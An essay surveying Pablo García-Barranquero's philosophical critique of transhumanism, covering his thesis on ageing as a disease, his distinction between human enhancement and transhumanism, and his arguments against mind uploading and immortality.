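# Pablo García-Barranquero's critique of transhumanism

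## García-Barranquero, the Málaga group and the Spanish-language debate

Pablo García-Barranquero, a Spanish philosopher of biology and medicine at the University of Málaga, rejects both transhumanism and bioconservatism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human beings and, as García-Barranquero reads them, to leave the human species behind. Bioconservatives, including Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, hold that technology should not alter basic features of human life such as ageing and mortality. García-Barranquero defends the medical treatment of ageing and human enhancement, which means raising particular human capacities above their usual level to improve people's lives, without aiming to create a new species.

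Transhumanists use the word "transhumanism" broadly. In a 1990 article that helped to found the movement, the philosopher Max More described transhumanism as a set of philosophies that would guide people towards a posthuman condition. Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at Málaga and the central figure in what follows, starts from that definition in *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafío posthumano* and lists several ways to reach that condition: joining people to machines, improving them with drugs, or changing the genes they pass on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity far beyond the maximum a human can reach without new technology.

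Many transhumanists also expect a Singularity, a moment after which technological change is so fast and deep that nobody can foresee life beyond it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it around 2045, by which time he thinks machines will be improving themselves and people will keep up by merging with them. The most radical form of merger is mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer by scanning and emulating the brain. García-Barranquero (2020), in *Is Aging a Disease?*, uses the philosopher David Chalmers's description of the procedure, in which technicians freeze a brain, work through it layer by layer, record the neurons' positions and connections, and load the record into a computer model. The procedure destroys the original brain. Digital immortality is endless existence as such an uploaded mind, without a biological body. It differs from indefinite life,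 which is biological life without ageing and can still end through accident, violence or choice.

### The thesis of 2020

*Is Aging a Disease?* is García-Barranquero's doctoral thesis at Málaga. Diéguez supervised it with Andrés Moya, a geneticist at the University of Valencia, who helped with the biology. It begins with a conversation between García-Barranquero and his grandmother that raises four questions: what ageing is, how medicine could control or slow it, how people want to live longer, and whether they want to live forever, which his grandmother thinks would be boring. The four main chapters take these questions in order.

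The chapter on disease grew out of an article that García-Barranquero wrote with Cristian Saborido, a philosopher of medicine in Madrid, so both deserve credit for its argument. The article came out in 2022, according to the philosophers' directory PhilPeople.

They begin with an unresolved dispute over whether ageing is a disease. The biologist Leonard Hayflick and others deny that it is, on the grounds that ageing is natural. It happens to every animal that lives long enough, and evolution explains why. Natural selection has little effect on what happens to an organism after it has reproduced, so harmful effects that appear late in life persist, and some genes that help an animal when it is young may harm it later. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan replies that something natural can still be a disease, as tooth decay is, even though it is also universal. He counts ageing as a disease because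 it serves no biological function and damages the capacities an organism needs. Daniel Callahan and Eva Topinkova propose a compromise in which ageing is not really a disease, but medicine should treat it as if it were one because of the benefits.

García-Barranquero finds that most of the writers in this literature argue about whether ageing is a disease without first settling what a disease is, a question on which philosophers of medicine disagree. For naturalists such as Christopher Boorse, disease is a measurable drop in function below what is normal for a creature's species, sex and age. Since Boorse compares the old only with the old, ordinary ageing can hardly qualify. Normativists such as Lennart Nordenfelt hold that every judgement of health involves values, and that a disease is a condition people want to avoid. That definition is too broad on its own, because it also covers unemployment.

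The thesis takes a different route, which García-Barranquero calls pragmatist: medical practice settles what counts as a disease. Its maxim is that "everything that medicine conceptualizes as a disease is a disease". The wording matters, because doctors also attend births and perform cosmetic surgery without regarding pregnancy or an unloved nose as an illness. To explain how a concept can change for good reasons, García-Barranquero borrows from the philosopher Ingo Brigandt, who divides a scientific concept into three parts:

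- what the concept refers to;
- the inferences it allows scientists to draw;
- the goal for which they use it.

Plague is the easy example. At the end of the nineteenth century, bacteriologists found the bacillus that causes it, and doctors could then infer things from the word "plague" that no earlier doctor could have.

On this account, ageing is now going through such a change. Biologists used to speak of a general decline with time, but since 2013 many have worked with nine "hallmarks", including damage to the genome, shortening of the protective ends of chromosomes, and exhaustion of stem cells. They can therefore describe ageing as a set of cellular processes, and their goal has shifted from understanding it to intervening in it. The concept of ageing as a disease suits that goal, and García-Barranquero concludes that no theoretical reason remains to keep ageing off the medical agenda.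 He also warns that the label could stigmatise a large part of the population and force health systems to reallocate money.

This solution is neat, but it fits ageing, its own test case, awkwardly. García-Barranquero concedes that the medical profession does not normally treat ageing as a standard disease. If practice determines what counts as a disease, then ageing is not yet one, or is one only in the laboratories of biogerontologists, the scientists who study ageing. He more or less accepts this in the thesis, concluding that treating ageing as a disease "would make it such, at least for the moment". That leaves open whose practice counts when researchers and clinicians disagree.

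A harder problem is that doctors once classed homosexuality as a disease, along with "drapetomania", the supposed illness of slaves who ran away. Anyone who says those doctors were wrong at the time needs a standard that does not come from their practice. García-Barranquero answers that a change of concept is justified when it helps medicine reach its goals, and that moral and social change lay behind some of these reversals. This is plausible, but it makes the justification depend largely on the choice of goals, which is close to what the normativists had said all along.

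### Healthy years before extra years

If ageing belongs on the medical agenda, doctors need to decide what to do about it. García-Barranquero builds on the biologist David Gems, who wants medicine to act on the cellular damage that underlies the diseases of old age instead of fighting cancer, Alzheimer's and others one at a time. An anti-ageing treatment in this sense would succeed if it made many of those diseases start later, last less time or do less harm, whereas a cure would abolish ageing altogether, with certainty. Kass objects that "ageless bodies" would take away the life cycle that gives human existence its meaning. That objection applies to a cure but has much less force against a pill that postpones heart disease.

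Other writers had divided life extension into weak and strong forms, with the line at the record age of 122 years and 164 days, reached by Jeanne Calment. Weak extension would bring people up to that limit by about 2050, and strong extension would take them to 200 or 250 a few decades later. García-Barranquero thinks the line is in the wrong place. One person who reached 123 after the usual long decline would count as a case of strong extension, while a whole population living in good health to about 120 would not, though the second is clearly the greater achievement. It is also unknown whether a fixed biological limit exists. García-Barranquero compares a lifespan like Methuselah's 969 years to sprinting at 37 metres per second. Someone may well beat Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres, but it does not follow that sprinters will one day run that fast.

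So the aim is to lengthen the healthy part of life and shorten the frail part, even if the total stays the same. García-Barranquero would even prefer a life shorter than the Spanish average if body and mind worked well throughout. In the last of the four chapters, which became García-Barranquero (2021), in *Transhumanist Immortality*, he turns from longer life to endless life, which he rejects partly because a person can want not to die today without wanting to live forever.

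### What comes from Diéguez, and what does not

In the closing pages of the thesis, García-Barranquero presents his work as a continuation, on some points, of Diéguez's 2017 book on transhumanism. He mainly takes from Diéguez a sceptical attitude. In García-Barranquero's paraphrase, Diéguez tells the transhumanists that he has heard their promises and will start to believe them when they bring more serious ideas. Diéguez takes the same attitude in his essay on the Singularity. Kurzweil's timetable relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Diéguez answers that this was an industry's aspiration and never a law of nature, that no known exponential growth has continued without levelling off, and that faster calculation is not the same as intelligence. General-purpose models have since made the essay's description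 of artificial intelligence as useful only within narrow tasks, such as playing Go, out of date, but his objection to extrapolating from a curve does not depend on that description.

García-Barranquero also names four rules that the two philosophers share:

- judge each technology case by case;
- put common sense before personal interests;
- put goals for the whole population before individual feats;
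- rely on scientific and technological evidence.

The thesis lists the rules with almost no commentary, but they are easy to find in the earlier chapters. The second rule underlies a remark that transhumanists who say "we" want immortality should say "I". The third is the preference for a healthy population over another Jeanne Calment.

The rule about evidence needs some care, because García-Barranquero acknowledges in the thesis that his own anti-ageing treatments were still hypothetical in people. Their difference from mind uploading is large but only one of degree. Researchers had already slowed ageing in laboratory animals, whereas nobody had uploaded a mind of any kind. Diéguez reports in an interview with Eva Catalán, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables* (2025), that human trials have begun, with modest results so far.

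García-Barranquero does not always agree with his supervisor, Diéguez. Diéguez wrote in 2017 that everyone he knew would like to live past 100, perhaps to 150, in good condition. García-Barranquero replies that whether someone would want this depends on their circumstances, above all on whether the people they love are still there.

The thesis gets its urgency from the British researcher Aubrey de Grey, and García-Barranquero calls it a philosophical continuation of de Grey's work. De Grey holds that ageing causes so much suffering that medicine has a moral duty to defeat it, and he believes that the first person to live to 1,000 is already alive. García-Barranquero accepts the duty but does not adopt the prediction. De Grey is an odd influence to combine with Diéguez, who distrusts promises of this kind, and García-Barranquero spends much of the thesis working out how far one can follow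 de Grey without running into Diéguez's objections.

During García-Barranquero's research stays abroad, Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in Wellington who argues against radical enhancement, encouraged him to use stories and thought experiments, and Eric Juengst worked with him at Chapel Hill in North Carolina on the ethics of life extension. Francisco Lara's research group at the University of Granada treated him as a member for most of the four years, and in his thesis he credits conversations there with much of its bioethical focus. His connection to Granada lasted. The Universidad de Granada's profile of him gives a Granada address, and *El doble efecto de la pandemia en el discurso transhumanista* (García-Barranquero and Diéguez, 2022) lists both Málaga and Granada as his universities. His chapter on the Singularity followed in 2023 in a volume that Lara co-edited.

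### The debate in Spanish

Diéguez is the common reference in the Spanish-language debate. *La institucionalización del pensamiento transhumanista*, Quevedo Martín's 2023 survey of transhumanist politics, follows Diéguez's 2017 book, *Transhumanismo*, in dividing transhumanism into a radical branch that awaits the Singularity and a moderate one that would improve human biology. Quevedo Martín also draws on Diéguez's 2021 book, *Cuerpos inadecuados*, for the observation that some critics of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos in 2018, objected to the way he did it and not to the editing itself. In the 2025 interview with Catalán, Diéguez says uploading is science fiction and will remain so, but he would allow some enhancements under regulation, with neither a free market nor a total ban. García-Barranquero's position is close to this in substance, but he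 uses different terms. Diéguez classes biological enhancement as a kind of transhumanism, while García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) separate the two.

The advocates include José Luis Cordeiro and David Wood, whose 2018 book *La muerte de la muerte* ("The Death of Death") presents ageing as a curable disease and endless life as the best outcome. García-Barranquero accepts a version of the first claim but counts the book among the "totally speculative" proposals. He also makes the practical complaint that spectacular promises draw attention away from the slower results of biogerontologists.

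Religious critics start from different premises. Jaime Vilarroig, of the Universidad CEU Cardenal Herrera, argues in a short 2025 book that transhumanism is a secular religion with its own prophets and salvation. Juárez Pinto (2026), reviewing *Más allá de lo humano*, reports with evident sympathy the contrast between the Christian teaching that God became human and the transhumanist expectation that humans will become gods. Vilarroig also thinks immortality is both impossible and undesirable. García-Barranquero, an avowed atheist, reaches much the same verdict without appealing to a fixed human nature.

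Writing from Mexico, Espinoza Venzor (2025) attacks the anti-ageing wing of transhumanism on ecological grounds in *El movimiento transhumanista antienvejecimiento* and sees it as laying the foundations for an ecocide. Any defender of longer lives would have to answer this objection, and so would García-Barranquero, at least to the extent that healthier people also live longer.

Few Spanish-language authors seem to discuss García-Barranquero's own work. Quevedo Martín cites both of Diéguez's books but nothing by García-Barranquero, who was Diéguez's student. The works that the bibliographic database Dialnet lists as citing García-Barranquero's 2021 article on immortality include the 2022 article with Diéguez, an interview with Diéguez, and two pieces in journals of English studies and human rights. Part of the reason is probably that García-Barranquero's thesis and most of his later articles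 are in English and respond to English-speaking philosophers. His most direct exchanges have also been in English. In 2024 he and co-authors published replies to Susan Levin, on whether an ageless body would have to be posthuman, and to a critic named Räsänen, on whether ageing has desirable sides.

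## How García-Barranquero separates transhumanism from human enhancement

The reply to Susan Levin depends on a distinction between defending a life without ageing and being a transhumanist, which García-Barranquero took several years to draw. Levin had argued that nobody can rationally be confident that an ageless body would be better, because humans cannot understand a posthuman, ageless life. García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda (2024), in *An ageless body does not imply transhumanism*, answer that a person who stopped ageing need not become posthuman. Their sense of time would not have to change radically, so people today can discuss such a life rationally.

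García-Barranquero's earlier definition left little room for such a person. In the 2021 article on immortality, García-Barranquero describes transhumanism as a way of thinking about the transformation of human beings, who would use emerging technologies to enhance themselves "extraordinarily" and so become healthier, longer-lived and smarter. That description does not mention a new species, and most defenders of enhancement could accept it. In the article, transhumanists differ from other defenders of enhancement mainly in accepting no limit to it and treating the body as disposable.

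García-Barranquero's account of transhumanism draws mainly on three writers. He takes the idea of the posthuman and the main argument for endless life from Nick Bostrom, the assessment of the technologies' benefits and risks from the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, and the Singularity from Ray Kurzweil. By 2025 he focuses on Bostrom and Sandberg, on the grounds that much other transhumanist writing is of doubtful quality. Max More does not appear in the reference lists of the 2021, 2022 and 2025 articles. This omission is strange because More had already named a posthuman condition as the goal in his founding definition, which would have supported the reading García-Barranquero eventually reached.

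### The Transhumanist Declaration

The fullest statement of the movement's own views in this body of work is the Transhumanist Declaration, which García-Barranquero and Diéguez reproduce in Spanish in their 2022 article on the pandemic. They trace it to a manifesto that Natasha Vita-More circulated in 1983 and credit Bostrom with drafting and defending the later version. It has eight points, in substance as follows:

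1. Future science and technology will deeply affect humanity, and could overcome ageing, cognitive limits, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth.
2. Most human potential is still unrealised.
3. New technologies also carry serious risks, including the loss of most of what people value.
4. Research and careful deliberation should work out how to reduce the risks and speed up the benefits.
5. Reducing existential risks, protecting life and health, relieving grave suffering and improving foresight and wisdom deserve urgent funding.
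6. Policy should respect individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere and consider future generations.
7. The well-being of all sentient beings matters, including animals and any future artificial minds.
8. Individuals should have wide personal choice over technologies that might improve memory and concentration, extend life, assist reproductive choice or preserve them by freezing.

García-Barranquero and Diéguez had not yet settled who belonged to the transhumanist movement. They say in a footnote that the bioethicist Julian Savulescu is not a transhumanist, because he defends enhancement without taking up the cybernetic possibilities. Yet they also report that transhumanists have adopted his principle of procreative beneficence, the duty of prospective parents to select the child who can expect the best life, or at least one as good as anyone else's. They cite the philosopher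 John Harris alongside Bostrom for the wish to direct human evolution, but three years later García-Barranquero classed Harris as a defender of human enhancement, not a transhumanist.

### Better traits or a complete package

García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025), in *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, define transhumanists as people who want to remove the biological, cognitive, emotional and moral limits of human beings and create individuals of another species, *Homo excelsior*. Human enhancement is a looser category, which they admit covers a range of authors more than a movement. They acknowledge that Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, had already distinguished transhumanists by their belief that humanity ought to pursue enhancement until it controls its own evolution and passes into a posthuman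 existence. The 2025 article adds an account of what follows from that belief, along two axes.

García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández separate human enhancement from transhumanism partly by what each means by enhancement. They take from Savulescu the idea of raising capacities to improve people's lives, and contrast it with Bostrom's posthuman capacities and the desire they find in him for an existence radically unlike the present one. A drug that gradually raised people's IQ would belong to human enhancement, and superintelligence to transhumanism.

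They also take from Eric Juengst and David Moseley the idea that enhancement improves particular traits, not whole persons. Someone who wants one enhancement may therefore have to give up another, can accept one without accepting everything related to it, and can want more well-being without wanting to be perfect. For example, almost anyone would like to easily remember the contents of a university course, but a person who could forget nothing would also relive every heartbreak, and the enhancement could become a punishment.

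Transhumanists, by contrast, are supposed to want the "complete package of possible enhancements", with every intervention at its highest level and no worry about how the enhancements might interfere with one another. This is a rather sweeping description of transhumanists. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández later give a better argument for it, which is that the goal of living in a wholly artificial world might require psychological capacities that nobody has today. If so, the goal requires a combination of enhancements, and a transhumanist who wanted only some of them might not reach it.

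### A body to repair or to discard

The other difference is over the value of the biological body. Supporters of enhancement want to reduce the harm from disease and ageing but keep the body, because they think human beings can feel and understand the world as they do only through it. Transhumanists, on this reading, see the evolved body as poor hardware and believe that a person could survive without it.

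The clearest expression of this is Sandberg's idea of morphological freedom, the freedom to use technology to choose one's body, beyond the limits of human physiology and without restrictions from society or the state. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández concede in a footnote that a modest version is partly compatible with human enhancement, since it lets people improve particular traits within ethical and biological limits. In the full version, people could replace their bodies entirely to take on a new identity, or exist without a body as an avatar. That would be possible only in a digital environment, which is why digital immortality, unlike indefinite life, belongs with transhumanism.

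They set out twelve contrasts in a table. These seven do most of the work:

| Point of contrast | Human enhancement | Transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities | More of what people already have | New ones, some still unknown |
| What changes | Specific traits | The whole person |
| Relation between enhancements | Separate choices | One inseparable package |
| Time horizon | The present and near future | The distant future and existential risks |
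| The body | Makes human life possible, with some room for improvement | An intrinsic limit, and expendable |
| Length of life | Longer life, less disease | Digital immortality |
| Use of biological enhancement | To live better | To move beyond the species |

The last row matters most because the same treatment can appear on both sides of it. Transhumanists also accept biological enhancement, but as a step toward something else.

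### Purpose against size

Nicholas Agar had drawn the line by the size of the change. Moderate enhancement takes a capacity to a level within or close to current human potential, and radical enhancement takes it far beyond. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, sets out Agar's reasons for rejecting the radical kind. People who changed that much might find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, and so lose their connection with who they had been. Unenhanced people might lose moral status relative to the enhanced, and unenhanced scientists might no longer understand the science of their time. All of these worries grow with the size of the change, so it makes sense for Agar to use size as his criterion.

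García-Barranquero had already rejected a purely quantitative line between moderate and radical life extension in a short abstract, *Old ideas from a new philosophical model*. In 2025 he and Alonso Fernández rejected Agar's line as a substitute for their own. A transhumanist would gladly take small steps if they were the easier way to a new species, and a supporter of human enhancement could back a radical improvement in one capacity that left the species intact. The two authors quote Jon Rueda, a philosopher at Granada, who adds that a non-transhumanist may even accept a new species as a side effect, as long as the benefits to people are what justify the enhancement.

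Their example compares a life of 200 years with one of 1,000. If longer life is an enhancement, they say, a transhumanist will generally think 1,000 years better than 200. A supporter of enhancement might prefer 200 years, which would be long enough to complete many projects that people now leave unfinished, but not so different from life today.

Lives of 200 and 1,000 years both far exceed the human record, so Agar's two grades do not obviously explain the disagreement. Purpose alone does not obviously explain it either. Someone might want 1,000 years to spend with family, with no interest in founding a species, and the reason for choosing 200 is partly that it is closer to what people know, which concerns the size of the extension, not its purpose. The example separates a person who has a reason to stop from one who thinks more is always better. That distinction is useful and fits the contrast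 between "better" and "perfect" in the article's subtitle, but it is not the same as the distinction between improving people and replacing them.

Aubrey de Grey's prediction of a 1,000-year life should make him a transhumanist if lifespan is the test, but his stated purpose places him on the side of human enhancement. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández cite him for a way of rejuvenating the organism without appealing to immortality. García-Barranquero had earlier opened his thesis with a remark in which de Grey denies that he is after living to 1,000 and says he wants to let people avoid death for as long as they wish.

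### Savulescu and Harris on moral enhancement

The disagreement between Savulescu and Harris is the article's main evidence that supporters of enhancement do not endorse enhancements as a package. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue that science has given people the power to do enormous harm with nuclear and biological weapons, while their moral capacities have not kept up. Greater intelligence would make people better at solving conflicts but also better at hurting one another. They think education and cultural change are probably too slow for threats this complex and urgent, so they want to improve moral capacities as well, by biotechnological means if necessary.

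Harris objects that if such an intervention prevented people from wanting or doing evil, it would take away something essential to free will, even though humanity might benefit. He can still support other enhancements. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández count all three philosophers as enhancement authors because each judges enhancements one at a time, by what they would do for people. Lyreskog and McKeown similarly note that supporters of one type of enhancement often reject another, and Brennan places Persson and Savulescu among the "biomoderates", who accept some enhancements and refuse others.

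The example fits less well with the table's row on time horizons. Persson and Savulescu start from threats to the future of humanity, which the table lists under transhumanism, and their remedy would hardly be short-term. This mismatch does not refute the distinction, but it suggests that some of the twelve contrasts describe typical attitudes and would not reliably separate transhumanism from human enhancement.

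### Enhancement as a goal of medicine

Rueda, García-Barranquero and Lara (2021) give enhancement a purpose of its own in *Doctor, please make me freer*. They imagine a patient who asks a doctor for a drug that would make her freer. Doctor House, from the television series, thinks medicine exists to fight disease and would send her to the self-help section of the nearest library.

They give two reasons against House. First, the line between treatment and enhancement is often arbitrary. Growth hormone counts as treatment for a boy who lacks the hormone and as enhancement for an extremely short boy who does not, and it seems unfair to help only the first. Second, medicine has never been purely curative. They cite Christopher Boorse, whose naturalist account of disease House might have expected to rely on, but who points to Hippocratic contraception and Victorian anaesthesia in childbirth, neither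 of which treated a disease.

An invented colleague, Doctor Welfare, would enhance healthy people whenever doing so increases their well-being. But if well-being means getting what one prefers, a person who has learned to expect very little may be satisfied and still badly off. Better information does not always solve this problem, since an informed person may still ask to have a healthy limb amputated.

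Rueda and colleagues use the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Capabilities are the real opportunities people have to do and be things, and "functionings" are what they actually do with those opportunities. On this view, medicine should widen people's opportunities to pursue well-being and let them choose how to live. They develop the example of procedural autonomy, the ability to examine one's preferences critically and make them one's own. This ability depends on memory, self-control and anticipating consequences. Drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate might improve some of these in healthy people, as might brain stimulation and, later, genetic techniques. Treatment would still have priority for public resources. Theo Papaioannou objects that enhancing healthy people increases inequality, but Rueda and colleagues reply that this depends on who gets access.

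This proposal gives doctors a reason to enhance people that is unrelated to creating a new species, but it does not set a limit on enhancement. Rueda and colleagues cite Kurzweil alongside Harris and Savulescu for the idea that enhancement could free people from their biological limits. A believer in morphological freedom also asks for more opportunities and less interference, and could claim to have reasons for valuing life as an avatar. In 2025 García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández insist that a supporter of enhancement would never defend an infinite range of life projects, but the capability approach does not explain why the range should be limited to embodied lives.

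García-Barranquero's idea of well-being also shifts. In the 2021 article on immortality he adopts a welfarist notion of living better from Savulescu, Sandberg and Guy Kahane, but in the article with Rueda and Lara he criticises welfarism. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because he mostly criticises equating well-being with satisfied preferences, while the notion he borrows concerns a person's chances of leading a good life. It is still awkward that Sandberg, one of the two main transhumanists of 2025, helped to write a definition that García-Barranquero uses against transhumanism.

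### Cases that cross the line

The Declaration is the most obvious problem for the "complete package". Its eighth point supports individuals' freedom to choose among technologies and doesn't oblige anyone to use them. Someone who wanted a longer life but refused every change to the mind could sign the Declaration. The third and fourth points call for attention to risks, which is hard to reconcile with seeing no danger in combining enhancements. None of the eight points, as García-Barranquero and Diéguez reproduce them, mentions leaving the human species behind.

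García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández do not discuss this difficulty. They could answer that the Declaration states what transhumanists want society to permit, and that Bostrom and Sandberg say elsewhere what they hope people will become. That reply is fair and would defend the claim about those two writers, but it would not support the claim that any transhumanist wants the whole package.

They address Harris's "directed evolution", the proposal that humans should take control of their evolution until they become a new and better species. Taken at face value, this makes Harris a transhumanist by their own definition. They offer two readings. Harris may only be accepting that many drastic changes could together bring about the end of *Homo sapiens*, which Rueda's allowance for side effects would cover. Or he may be calling for a constant effort to perfect humanity while preserving the qualities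 worth passing on. They use the name *Homo excelsior* for this second reading, as they had for the transhumanists' new species. They do not say which reading is right, although Harris's place on the enhancement side depends on it.

Brennan, a philosopher at Glasgow, proposes a "weak transhumanism" that keeps the goal of radical enhancement but reaches it through a series of moderate enhancements over many generations. Each step must be moderate compared with the person's own starting point, measured at the age of two or later. Some enhancements would therefore have to come before birth or in early childhood, when a child has little settled identity to lose. Each generation could vote to stop, and if the only available next step were radical, society should not take it.

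García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández cite Brennan in support of their view, with some justification, since he shows that a transhumanist can be patient. But for a very long time his programme would look like theirs: limited, gradual and open to refusal. Two people could vote for the same treatment in every generation, one because it prevents disease and the other because it brings the posthuman closer. Knowing their different purposes would not help a health ministry decide whether to fund the treatment, although García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández want their distinction to help with such decisions. Their practical advice also relies on feasibility and acceptability. They prefer moderate extensions of healthy life to mind uploading on both grounds, and a transhumanist's reasons for wanting either would not change that.

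They also consider the objection that the two projects will eventually converge, as biological improvements accumulate and combine with machines until people have changed completely. They answer that whether enhancement must lead to transhumanism is "an empirical problem that only time will resolve", and that for now the differences are real. Time could show whether the changes accumulate, but not whether the result should count as transhumanism. If purpose is what distinguishes the two projects, people who became posthuman by accident, while trying only to stay healthy, would never have been transhumanists. Anyone who finds that strange is also judging by the outcome, in which case the size of the change matters after all.

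## Why not wanting to die is not wanting to live forever

The transhumanist case for endless life starts from most people's belief that being alive is good and dying is bad. García-Barranquero shares this belief, and he opens his 2021 article on immortality by admitting that he does not want to die today and is confident he will feel the same tomorrow. But he denies that this commits him to wanting to live forever.

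He takes the opposing argument from Nick Bostrom and sets it out in four steps:

1. People normally value being alive.
2. So they normally want not to die.
3. They also have an implicit desire for an indefinitely longer life.
4. So they normally want to live, potentially, forever.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this reasoning the immortalist fallacy. Most people will say no if asked whether they want to die, and most may also say no if asked whether they want to live forever. Hauskeller thinks a person can sincerely give both answers, even though they look contradictory because the only way to avoid living forever is to die. It also does not follow from not wanting to die that death is an evil or that endless life is a good. If it did, he says, one could equally argue that anyone who does not want to live forever must find life an evil and dying a good.

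### "Under these circumstances"

García-Barranquero agrees with Hauskeller but complains that neither Hauskeller nor Bostrom explains the word "normally". It could mean ideally, generally, most of the time or for most people, and the argument changes with each meaning. García-Barranquero replaces it with "under these circumstances", which covers the psychological, social and historical setting in which a person answers the question.

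An eighty-year-old woman who enjoys her life might want, every day, to live one more day, but say no when asked whether she wants to live forever. She is not contradicting herself, because each wish concerns only the next day, and she never has to want all the days to come. Bostrom also cannot assume that she will keep wanting another day. She wants one while her mind is clear and her sister is alive, but she might not under other circumstances.

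García-Barranquero relies mainly on the point that whether death is good or bad depends on the circumstances. Many people would regard death as a release from a persistent vegetative state, and some samurai killed themselves to atone for dishonour. He concludes that neither death nor life is good or bad in itself, and that a mortal who fears death and an immortal who longs for it could both be reacting sensibly.

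The new wording explains Hauskeller's apparent contradiction well, since the two answers concern different circumstances. Some of what García-Barranquero builds on it is less convincing. He says that anyone who does not want to live forever must want to die under some set of circumstances, but the woman of eighty may have no wishes about the year 3000. He also allows at one point that someone who does not want to die may implicitly want to live forever under present circumstances. Bostrom could accept that condition and keep most of his argument.

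In a footnote, García-Barranquero goes further. Following Aubrey de Grey, he says it is incoherent to have any opinion about how attractive it is to live forever, or to 1,000, or even to 100, because whether people want to die depends on how good their lives are at the time. But this would also make it incoherent to reject living forever, as he does throughout the article.

### What could go wrong with uploading

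Someone who did want to live forever would still need a way to do it. García-Barranquero takes the transhumanists' method to be mind uploading. He borrows two objections to it from David Chalmers, who asks whether an uploaded version of a person would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers's "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with any experience. According to García-Barranquero, Bostrom and Kurzweil treat the mind as something like software, a pattern of information that can run on different hardware. On this view, consciousness is one of the mind's functions, comparable to a laptop's ability to monitor itself, detect viruses and understand voice commands. He objects that people hardly know what consciousness is and cannot be certain that it is all that makes them who they are.

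Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. Transhumanists see running several avatars and keeping an emergency copy as benefits of uploading, but such copies make the problem of identity easier to see. If technicians load one brain record into two computers, two beings will remember the same childhood and then start to lead different lives. They cannot both be the original person, and neither has a better claim to be that person than the other. Some philosophers, most famously Derek Parfit, would say that strict identity matters less than having someone who continues one's memories and plans. But García-Barranquero also wants a life in which he would recognise himself.

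Nicholas Agar describes two possible outcomes of uploading. If computers can think consciously, the uploaded person survives with far greater mental powers, and if they cannot, uploading is "a novel way to commit suicide". This leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is a different person. García-Barranquero adds another possibility, in which the person survives, but neither they nor the world around them is what they wanted.

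This last objection would stand even if engineers and philosophers answered both of Chalmers's questions in the transhumanists' favour. It is hard to say how much weight it deserves, because García-Barranquero says that paradise and hell are equally probable but adds that nobody knows whether they are the only two options. Without a list of the possible outcomes, there is no basis for giving them equal odds, so the objection is a reason for caution but not for expecting a nightmare. It is strongest if the uploaded person has no way out.

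A more modest digital project does not depend on the person surviving. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) suggest that a chatbot trained on someone's writings could finish their novel or keep talking to their family, and so provide some of the goods people seek in a longer life. García-Barranquero's publications listed on PhilPeople include a comment on this proposal, *Who Achieves What?* (2025), which concerns the subjective side of those goods.

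### Life without death

García-Barranquero also argues more generally that a life without death would be unfamiliar. People worry about death and imagine removing it while life as they know it stays the same. He thinks this is impossible, because life and death depend on each other so closely that without death, life would become something else. Transhumanists tell people not to fear this new life, since it comes with the conquest of death and would be better than the present one. He asks whether conquering death would be worth it if the new life hardly resembled the present one.

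García-Barranquero wants more life for specific experiences. He would like to admire the sunset at Oriental Bay in Wellington, read *The Divine Comedy* and watch *Blade Runner 2049* again. He grants that a successful upload could do all of this in a virtual world, but he cannot know whether he would do it in anything like the way he wants now.

The argument does not justify the step from "different" to "unfamiliar". A life without death differs from a mortal life in at least that respect, so Y′ cannot be exactly Y. But vaccines and antibiotics prevented many childhood deaths, which changed family life a good deal without making it unrecognisable. García-Barranquero would need to show which of people's present interests and values depend on being mortal. His main reason is that people's idea of life depends on the kind of creature they are, and an upload would no longer be *Homo sapiens*.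 That is more a reason to worry about losing the body than about losing death.

García-Barranquero's own proposal, indefinite life, keeps the body. Transhumanists see the body as a weakness, but he considers it a virtue because it makes death possible, including when a person wants it. When he asks himself how many more years he would like, he considers ten and a hundred and settles on "a little more for now".

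Indefinite life also differs from immortality in the risk of death. García-Barranquero quotes Agar's point that an immortal being has no chance of dying in any future period, while a being that does not age always has some chance, though that chance does not rise with age. If the chance is *p* each year, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, about half of an unageing population would die within 693 years, and about 1 person in 22,000 would survive 10,000 years.

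People in that population would live about 1,000 years on average. García-Barranquero's ideal sets no upper limit on lifespan, so in a fairly safe world it would lead to lives that long even if no one aimed for them.

### Is transhumanist immortality obligatory?

García-Barranquero says that transhumanists would make immortality obligatory, and much of the nightmare depends on that claim. Kurzweil expects the Singularity to affect everyone, and García-Barranquero takes this to mean that everyone would have to accept its changes. He also thinks digital immortality would guarantee that a person never dies, and that transhumanists would find it strange for anyone to want to end a life once technology had conquered death.

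This does not show that they would deny anyone the choice. An event can affect everybody without forcing everybody to upload, just as cars changed the lives of people who never drove. The guarantee against dying is partly García-Barranquero's own assumption. He notes that a computer virus could erase uploaded people, and that Kurzweil says their survival depends on someone taking care of the information, but he still treats digital immortality as complete.

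In a passage that García-Barranquero and Diéguez quote in their 2022 article, Kurzweil expects our mortality to be in our own hands and says we will be able to live as long as we want, which is different from living forever. De Grey's stated aim is to let people avoid death for as long as they wish, and even Bostrom qualifies his conclusion with the word "potentially". García-Barranquero wants people to be able to decide when to end their lives, so on this point he is very close to all three.

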